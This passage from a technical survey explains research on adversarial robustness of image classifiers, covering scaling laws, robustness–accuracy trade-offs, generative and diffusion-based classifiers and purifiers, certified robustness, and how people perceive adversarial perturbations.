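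Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. On clustered data, gradient descent finds fragile networks at any width. In the scaling study described below, a network with 79 million parameters was more robust than one with 267 million because it was trained on more images with the same amount of compute.

The law also concerns only the fit to the training set. Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robustness on new data, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, have now proved some connections. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, R the squared error on clean training data, and ρ the length of the attack. The robust error on new data then exceeds the robust error on the training data by at least

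σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

whenever this is positive. If σ² is 0.25, the fit is perfect and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. A very smooth model that has memorised noisy labels does well under attack on its training set, but on new data it can't do better than the noise. Smoothness therefore doesn't make a robust fit carry over to new examples.

More and colleagues also found that, without the assumption of concentration, the minimum Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d). This order stays the same when they analyse robust error over the whole class of smooth functions. When they consider only functions with a small error, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and doubling the number of images would barely change it. The requirement of 154 million parameters therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about how the images are distributed.

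### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson's group measured directly how robustness grows with size. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by a score called FID, which is zero when generated images have the same statistics as real ones. The whole study took 238 training runs. The group fitted the results with

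L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss (a mixture of clean and adversarial loss), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Both B and E depend on image quality. With one of the best generators, E was 0.56, and the fit puts it at 0.48 for a perfect generator.

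With good images, the best use of more computing power is to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate. Ten times the computing power is best used to train a network with about three times as many parameters on about three times as many images. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for its data. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59 per cent, compared with 70.69 for the record network. The group then trained their largest network, which reached 73.71 per cent and still led the RobustBench list in spring 2026.

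Robust accuracy is forecast to rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the little over 10^21 used for the record network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is fragile, and this one assumes WideResNets and the training methods of 2024. A different design can shift the curve. Wu's transformer did slightly better than the record network, though it was trained on 50 million generated images of lower quality and the record network on 300 million. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would require better algorithms and architectures. Still, the fit predicted the results of several new training runs well, and the gain since 2024 has been small.

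Other scaling studies give more encouraging results, but for easier or different problems. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13 percentage points. However, that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, which are much easier to resist than a worst-case search. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied how much compute adversarial training needs to bring one attack's success rate against text classifiers below 10 per cent. The amount fell from about 0.3 per cent of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

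### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson's group suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels, which could explain why robust accuracy would level off at 90 per cent. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network.

The three people correctly classified about 64 per cent of the attacked images they were shown, and did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified every other attacked image correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 correctly classified 44 per cent of the same attacked images, which gives 85.31 per cent on the same assumption.

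The group called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some because they had become ambiguous. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

The usual assumption that changes within the budget never alter the human label fails for about 7 per cent of the test set. Leaving out these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and estimated human accuracy from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent. Invalid images explain part of the network's shortfall from 100 per cent, but it still trails people by about 17 points when they are excluded.

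The trial was small, and the raters knew the project. The comparison also favours people in one respect, since the attack targeted the network, not them. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a small change can hide much of what a person needs to see. The share of invalid images may differ for larger photographs.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

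"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" analyses a constructed task in which the label is 1 or −1. One input equals the label 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 10,000 inputs are each only weakly related to the label, with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak inputs gives the right answer 99.87 per cent of the time, but an attacker who changes each by 0.06 reverses their averages and reduces this to 0.13 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack. The paper proves that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy.

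It is less clear whether photographs are like this. In Yang's measurements, the classes were far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Clean and robust accuracy have also mostly risen together since 2017, which fits poorly with a fixed trade-off. Wu's best transformer classifies 95.76 per cent of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 94.78 per cent for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, which has a robust accuracy of zero.

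Comparing a robust network with an older ordinary one understates the loss in clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at the budget of 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. The ten most robust networks averaged 93.65 per cent, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 per cent.

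Some of this drop in clean accuracy comes from how engineers set the training loss. A higher β in TRADES puts more weight on consistent answers under attack and is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness. But when Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 while training with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy fell from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22 to 70.69 per cent. More data seem to have removed part of the conflict between the two, but a gap to the best ordinary classifiers remains.

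### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 0.031. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can change one value from 0 to 1, or spread the change over a few pixels. The training objective doesn't cover such images, even if a person would hardly notice the difference.

Stalder and colleagues warn that adversarial training can fail against attacks it didn't include and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them. In their tests, a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training resisted most attacks well, but its accuracy fell to 20.9 per cent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different method to search for a very small change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten RobustBench networks under L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets (L1 limits the sum of the changes) revealed worst-case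 failures that a test with one norm had missed.

Engineers can train against more kinds of attack, but each one adds computation and still covers only inputs close to the training images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) found that, further away, even the most robust networks confidently assign vast numbers of images to classes that people would not.

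## Classifiers that model the input distribution itself

A more direct remedy than adversarial training is to learn how likely every possible input is. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the density of inputs x within each class y, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the overall density of the input. An ordinary classifier can ignore most of an image, but a density depends on every pixel, so a classifier that uses one might be harder to fool. It can also decline to answer when p(x) is very low.

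### An idealised Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network can recognise unfamiliar inputs without modelling the images themselves. It averages the predictions of all the parameter settings that fit the training data, weighted by their probability, instead of using a single setting. These settings agree on the training data but may disagree elsewhere, so on unfamiliar inputs the average tends towards equal probabilities for all classes.

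In the earlier example of data on a line, the score was x1 + k·x2, and the data did not determine k. Suppose k follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. At the point (1, −0.02), the answer is wrong only when k exceeds 50, which has a probability of 31 per cent. Further off the line, at (1, −0.1), the probability of a wrong answer is 46 per cent. A single network with k = 100 gets both points wrong, while averaging the predictions over k favours the right answer with little confidence.

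In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that an idealised Bayesian network can't make confident mistakes, either on slightly altered images or on meaningless ones. The network has to meet two conditions:

- Its answer stays the same under every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as shifting a photograph sideways.
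- Its uncertainty is high everywhere except close to the training images and their transformed versions.

The proof relies on the network's output being continuous. Each training image therefore has a small ball around it in which the network gives the same confident answer. Outside these balls, the network has low confidence, so every input gets either the label of a nearby training image or no confident label. The condition on transformations keeps the network from rejecting nearly every new input. On the two concentric spheres, for example, a network whose output doesn't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotating that point produces all the others on its sphere.

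The condition on uncertainty comes close to assuming the result. Gal and Smith say that they did not prove such a network exists, and they admit that it is very hard to list the transformations that preserve the label of a real photograph.

To see how close a real network could get, Gal and Smith generated artificial digits whose true density they could calculate. The density fell as an attack altered the digits, even while they still looked like digits. They then built a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and found that its uncertainty was higher where the density was lower. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 changed an ordinary network's label for 97 per cent of the images. It changed the Bayesian network's label for 32 per cent, not far above the 23 per cent for random noise of the same size. However, each step of the attack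 used the gradient of one freshly sampled network, and averaging gradients over many samples might have made the attack stronger.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large data sets. A common substitute is dropout, which switches off units at random and treats the resulting networks as samples from the distribution over networks. Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, places far from the data where the network was still confident, and used them to make meaningless images that it confidently classified as digits. Combining several dropout networks closed only some of the holes, so practical Bayesian networks of this kind only partly meet the condition on uncertainty.

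### One generative model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a true generative classifier. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder contains a generator that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and it provides a lower bound on any image's log-density. The classifier labels an image as follows:

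1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, looking for a likely code whose generated image is close to the input.
2. It gives the digit a score, which falls with the squared distance between the input and the generated image, and also with how unusual the code is.
3. It chooses the digit with the highest score. If all the scores are very low, a small constant in the formula makes the ten probabilities nearly equal.

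These scores change only gradually as the input changes. Suppose the closest "4" that the model can generate is 3 units from the input, and the closest "9" is 5 units away. A perturbation of length ε changes each distance by at most ε. If the codes are equally likely, the attacker needs a perturbation at least 1 unit long to make the two distances equal. Using this kind of calculation, Schott and colleagues guaranteed robustness to L2 changes of 0.69 on average, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with similar accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code.

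They also attacked the classifier with many methods, including one designed for it. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST. An image counts as correct only if every attack of the given type failed.

| Classifier | No attack | L2 budget 1.5 | L-infinity budget 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
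| Generative classifier | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Generative classifier, pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network did best under the L-infinity budget it was trained for, but it failed completely when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. The plain generative classifier did badly on the L-infinity test and well on the other two. This makes sense because its score depends on L2 distance, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4. Rounding each pixel to black or white fixed most of this weakness, but it works only because images of handwritten digits are already almost purely black and white.

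The generative classifier's mistakes also made more sense to people, because the smallest changes that fooled it often produced an image partway between two digits. The group altered random noise step by step to raise each classifier's confidence that the noise showed a "1". The ordinary network and Madry's network became at least 90 per cent confident about unrecognisable images, whereas the generative classifier did not give confident labels to images unlike its training data.

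The search over codes makes it hard to compute an exact gradient, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give their classifier an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and released the model so that others could attack it. A first attempt to apply the approach to CIFAR-10 classified only 54 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

### What a label is worth in bits

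Better density models for photographs already existed, but they were also poor classifiers. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced the problem to the training objective. They used flow models, which turn an image into random noise through reversible steps and so give its exact density. Training raises the average log-density of the training images, which is equivalent to compressing them into as few bits as possible.

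Their CIFAR-10 model used 3.47 bits for each of a photograph's 3,072 values, or about 10,700 bits per photograph. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the photograph belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, about 0.03 per cent of the total. A model that ignores the class can therefore score almost as well on this measure as one that uses it perfectly.

This model classified only 56.8 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised its accuracy to 83.2 per cent but increased its code length to 3.54 bits per value. The increase is about 215 bits per photograph, 65 times the information in the label, so training on density alone would favour the less accurate classifier. On MNIST, where the class largely determines which pixels are black, a model trained on density alone reached 96.9 per cent accuracy.

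Even an accurate generative classifier may not detect its own mistakes. A lead of only about 20 bits in log-likelihood over each of the other classes is enough to give a label a probability of 99.999 per cent. Total log-likelihood varies between photographs by much more than that, so a photograph of a cat with the label "dog" doesn't stand out as an unlikely combination.

Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the model's density dropped between the two digits, as it should. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned the blends a slightly higher density, on average, than real photographs. A detector with a density threshold accepted all the blends, although it rejected 21 per cent of real test photographs.

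One attack exploits this by starting from a real image of the wrong class and moving towards the image under attack, keeping the wrong label and staying above the threshold throughout. It succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST. When the group put digits on photographic backgrounds, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent, but the model again gave blended images likelihoods as high as those of real ones. The difficulty therefore comes from the content of a photograph that is unrelated to its class.

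Another of their constructions shows that a much better density model would not necessarily solve this. Almost all of class A lies in a thin shell around a ball, and almost all of class B lies much further out. Both classes also have a few points inside the ball, say one in a million for A and one in a billion for B, so a point there is almost certainly an A. A model could match B's distribution exactly but spread A evenly over the ball and the shell.

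In 500 dimensions, if the ball has a radius of 1 and the shell is 0.1 thick, the ball makes up only 2 × 10^−21 of their combined volume. The model therefore gives A almost no probability inside the ball and confidently labels every point there B. An attacker can move any A from the shell into the ball with a step of about 0.1 or less. This raises the model's density at that point, so a density-based detector doesn't flag it. Almost half of all the data are vulnerable to this attack, even though the model mislabels only about one A in a million when there is no attack.

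### Photographs less likely than house numbers

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already cast doubt on rejecting low-density inputs. The group trained a flow model on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then measured the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The model needed 3.46 bits per value for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density roughly 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

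Two other types of density model also assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on, and a flow model trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the effect largely to the mean and variance of each dataset.

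A distribution of 3,072 independent normal numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how this can happen. Its density is highest where all the numbers are zero, but almost no samples fall near that point. Samples with the same mean but half the standard deviation lie closer to it, so their typical density under the original distribution is about 10^500 times that of the original samples.

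One response is to accept only inputs whose density is close to the average for the training data, rejecting those that look too likely or too unlikely. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that both tests can fail even with an exactly correct density, because a density depends on the coordinates that describe the data.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that bright values are the most common. If a file stores z = x⁴ instead, the density of z is the old density divided by the derivative of x⁴:

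2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

Now the darkest values have the highest density, although the pictures are the same. If the file stores x², every value has a density of 1, and neither test can reject anything. Le Lan and Dinh showed that, under weak assumptions, such a recoding can make a distribution uniform in any number of dimensions. They concluded that identifying anomalies requires a further assumption about what counts as unusual.

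Their argument doesn't apply to the choice between classes. A change of coordinates divides every class's density at a given point by the same number, which cancels in Bayes' rule. A classifier with perfect class densities would still classify correctly wherever at least one of them is nonzero, but the densities alone would not be enough to decide which inputs to reject.

### Repairing images before classification

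A defence can also try to repair an unlikely image instead of rejecting it. PixelDefend, from 2018, used a density model to move each image towards more likely ones and then passed it to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues listed it among several defences of this type that failed when Athalye's group examined them. They said these defences failed because many adversarial images already look like normal data and because the classifier that receives the repaired image is as fragile as before.

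Diffusion models offered a more powerful way to repair attacked images. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure achieved a robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent on CIFAR-10 in its original 2022 test.

That test did not use the exact gradient, because the repair runs a network dozens of times in a row, and storing every run takes a lot of memory. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) recomputed parts of the calculation instead of storing them and averaged the gradient over ten random draws. On 512 test images, this cut DiffPure's robust accuracy at the L-infinity budget of 8/255 from 71.29 to 44.53 per cent. The repaired images still looked like the right class, but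 enough of the perturbation survived to fool the classifier that then labelled them.

Later tests have been harsher still:

- *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing attacks on DiffPure insufficient and used more attack steps and more random draws.
- *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a limited attack on a weaker purifier with nine steps. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1 per cent after 100 attack steps. At 16 images a day on each high-end graphics processor, the test took two processors two days, which implies a sample of only 64 images.
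- *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of zero for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes over large areas. The denoiser tends to leave such changes in place. DiffBreak doesn't keep to the usual norm limits, so this result isn't comparable with the others.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences because it can't follow their gradients properly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a different kind of measurement, which suggests why purification is unreliable. Purifiers seldom restored the response to the original image, and more often weakened the perturbation or changed its direction.

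Simple repairs do no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on pictures of web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3 per cent against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 per cent.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

Since the weak point was the ordinary classifier behind the purifier, Chen and colleagues removed it and used the diffusion model itself to choose the label. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and many such models also take a class label as a hint. If the label is right, the prediction should be slightly better. The diffusion classifier works as follows:

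1. Add random noise to the image at each of many noise levels.
2. For each class y, let the model predict the noise with y as the hint, and average the weighted squared error over the noise levels. Call the result E_y.
3. Give class y a probability proportional to e^(−E_y).

If E_y is 5 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", the odds in favour of "cat" are e³, or about 20 to 1. This calculation follows from Bayes' rule because −E_y is, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x | y).

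Chen's group calculated that a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss would have a robust accuracy of 100 per cent. They took this as evidence that accurate density estimation leads to robustness. But the loss covered the test images as well as the training images. Such a model has memorised the test images, and an altered image is still much closer to its original than to any image of another class, so the result shows little about new images.

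Their real diffusion classifier did much worse, with a robust accuracy of 35.94 per cent. They therefore added a repair step called likelihood maximisation. Before classification, it takes five gradient steps to make the image more likely under the diffusion model, changing each value by at most 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 512 images. The last column is for an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

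| Method | No attack | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Repair step and ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Repair step and diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

The full method was more robust than the adversarially trained network under all three attacks, although it was trained without adversarial examples. Three older generative classifiers scored between 0 and 8.2 per cent at the L-infinity budget. But most of the gain at that budget came from the repair step, which raised an ordinary network's score to 71.68 per cent. The adversarially trained network was trained on images made by the same type of diffusion model, so for this attack the diffusion model was far more useful as a source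 of training images than as a classifier by itself.

The repair step is also the hardest part to test. An exact attack has to differentiate through the repair's gradient steps, which requires second derivatives and, for five steps, too much memory. Chen's group therefore ran the repair normally but left it out when they computed the gradient, a shortcut that Athalye's group had used against rounding. With a single repair step, they could compute the exact gradient, and robust accuracy was 69.53 per cent, two images lower than the 69.92 per cent they got with the shortcut.

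*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found this shortcut much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images a good deal. The shortcut may work better against Chen's repair step, which alters images less because its changes are limited to 8/255. The 75.67 per cent still calls for caution, because it was measured with an approximate attack and similar figures for purifiers have fallen sharply under exact attacks. RobustBench's rules exclude Chen's method because it runs an optimisation while classifying.

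Other researchers have tried to get robustness from a diffusion model with less computation. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal signals and reports good robustness without adversarial training. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that one such classifier's robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the classifier's randomness. That paper returns to adversarial training, using the diffusion model to generate training images and training the classifier's internal signals to resemble the diffusion model's.

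### Guarantees for diffusion classifiers

A proof of robustness would settle whether stronger attacks could succeed. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first proved an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the diffusion classifier without the repair step. The bound hardly depends on the number of pixels. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same under L2 changes of up to 0.156 on average, and it can never guarantee this for changes larger than 0.39.

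To get a stronger guarantee they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then no L2 change shorter than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.58. This closely resembles Ford's formula, in which the error rate in noise gives the distance to a flat boundary. Here the vote smooths the boundary, so the distance is a guaranteed minimum. In practice the vote comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

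An ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so Chen's group derived a version for noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 91.2 per cent and a guaranteed accuracy of 82.2 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 70.7 per cent at 0.5. The best earlier methods guaranteed about 5.6 and 6.1 percentage points less. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, its guaranteed accuracy at 0.5 was 38.3 per cent.

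Certifying one CIFAR-10 image requires 10,000 noisy copies of it, and the network must run on each copy once for every class at each of 100 or 1,000 noise levels. That comes to between 10 million and 100 million runs per image, though the paper gives figures ten times as high. Using the same noise for every class made the comparison between classes more reliable, so the group could use fewer noise levels and cut the computation about tenfold on CIFAR-10.

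The guarantees also cover much smaller changes than those used in the CIFAR-10 records. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, whereas a guarantee for L2 lengths up to 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of only about 2/255. Even at an L2 length of 1, the guaranteed accuracy was 38.2 per cent.

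## Comparing what networks and people recognise

Guarantees and benchmark scores for robust networks cover images within a small distance of a photograph. A network could pass all these tests and still differ from people in which images it classifies as cats. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this difference by exploring all the images that a network would classify as a cat with high confidence, including ones that look nothing like a photograph.

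### The perceptual manifold

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. Nobody can list such a set, so they drew samples from it:

1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Change the image by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
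3. Stop once the probability passes 0.9, and keep the image.

Repeating this up to a million times gives a cloud of points, whose dimension they estimated in two ways. The participation ratio uses the cloud's variances λ along its principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). The second neighbour is at least 10 per cent further away than the first 83 per cent of the time in 2 dimensions, but only 15 per cent of the time in 20 dimensions. This estimate is too low when the samples are sparse, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

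| Images | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
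| Samples from CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The group sampled images whose CLIP similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" was at least 0.6. The dimension was about the same when they used a meaningless control prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and a smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. But in moderately robust networks the dimension was still well above that of photographs. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. One with 71 per cent robust accuracy had its lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, for horses, dogs and deer, and some of its samples from those classes were recognisable.

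Salvatore's group proposes that this explains adversarial examples. If a network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to almost any image, including photographs of dogs. To illustrate this, they modelled the set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

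(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The group concluded that networks won't become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds have as few dimensions as human concepts do.

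### What the measured dimension depends on

Mathematically, each of these sets has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for robust networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image's probability is above 0.9, it stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The two estimates therefore describe how the sampled images are spread, which depends on the sampling method.

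With an ordinary network, the samples may simply have the same dimension as the noise they start from. The paper reports that the squared distance between the starting noise and the finished sample falls towards zero for the networks with the highest dimensions, whereas the squared distance between two random images is about 512. The finished samples are therefore nearly the same as the starting noise, and an appendix shows that their frequency spectrum is as flat as that of white noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. Images of a single colour differ in only three numbers, so if the search started from those and moved as little, the ratio would be about 3.

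Another appendix repeats the search starting from photographs but reports only the distances. These were slightly shorter than the distances from noise and closely correlated with them, so noise is a reasonable stand-in for photographs when measuring distance. The appendix doesn't show that the dimension would also be the same.

The trend across networks could also come partly from the method. A robust network's output changes slowly, so the search has to move the image further before it can stop, and the noise then makes up less of the result. The 0.9 confidence threshold adds to this effect because it is much more extreme for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about photographs they classify correctly. Ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident. The search never succeeded for two combinations of network and class, one of which was horses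 in Bartoldson's record network.

The participation ratio can fall without the noise shrinking. Suppose the search leaves the noise unchanged, with a variance of 1/12 in each direction, and adds random amounts of ten fixed patterns, each with a variance of 5. The ratio drops from 3,072 to about 335, even though the samples vary at least as much as before in every direction.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the figure of 10 dimensions describes photographs, which are typical inputs, whereas the network's set includes everything it would label confidently. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs covered with random speckle. The speckle can vary independently in every pixel, so the set of images that people would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. That set may still be far smaller than the network's, but the paper doesn't measure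 its size.

The ellipsoid formula shows that high dimension alone does not bring a set close to everything. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 has an average squared distance of about 468, hardly less than that of a ten-dimensional set. The simulated ellipsoids came close because they were also wide, with radii between 6 and 30. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows.

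For CLIP, the required similarity of 0.6 is about twice what real photographs reach with simple descriptions, so the "bedroom" set excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms. The result for the meaningless prompt could mean that CLIP's concepts are badly misaligned with human ones, but it could equally mean that the measurement has little to do with the concept in the prompt.

The evidence that high dimension causes adversarial examples is weak, because it is a correlation across networks that differ in many other ways. None of them was trained specifically to lower its dimension. A direct test would train a network to do this and then check whether robust accuracy rises. The samples are better evidence that networks classify images differently from people. After only a slight change to random noise, an ordinary network classifies it as a cat with high confidence, and even the most robust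 networks confidently classify many images in which people would see nothing.

### Perturbations that change people's answers

Experiments that show people images close to real photographs give a more favourable picture of robust networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, hoping they would also fool people. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is visible but leaves the object recognisable.

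Each of the 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to images, which kept the perturbations' size and texture but almost eliminated their effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the upside-down ones. The average difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points, according to a later analysis.

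In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, for example "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. They chose the class that the perturbation was aimed at more often than chance. This is hard to explain by poor image quality, which could account for the earlier mistakes if the perturbations hid useful parts of the picture.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked which looked more like one of those classes. For example, a participant might have to choose which of two nearly identical photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat.

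With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the version the networks predicted 52 per cent of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect on people was tiny but statistically reliable, with 389 participants, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. When people had to name what was in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. People therefore seem to respond slightly to patterns they wouldn't normally notice, perhaps including some of the non-robust features that networks use.

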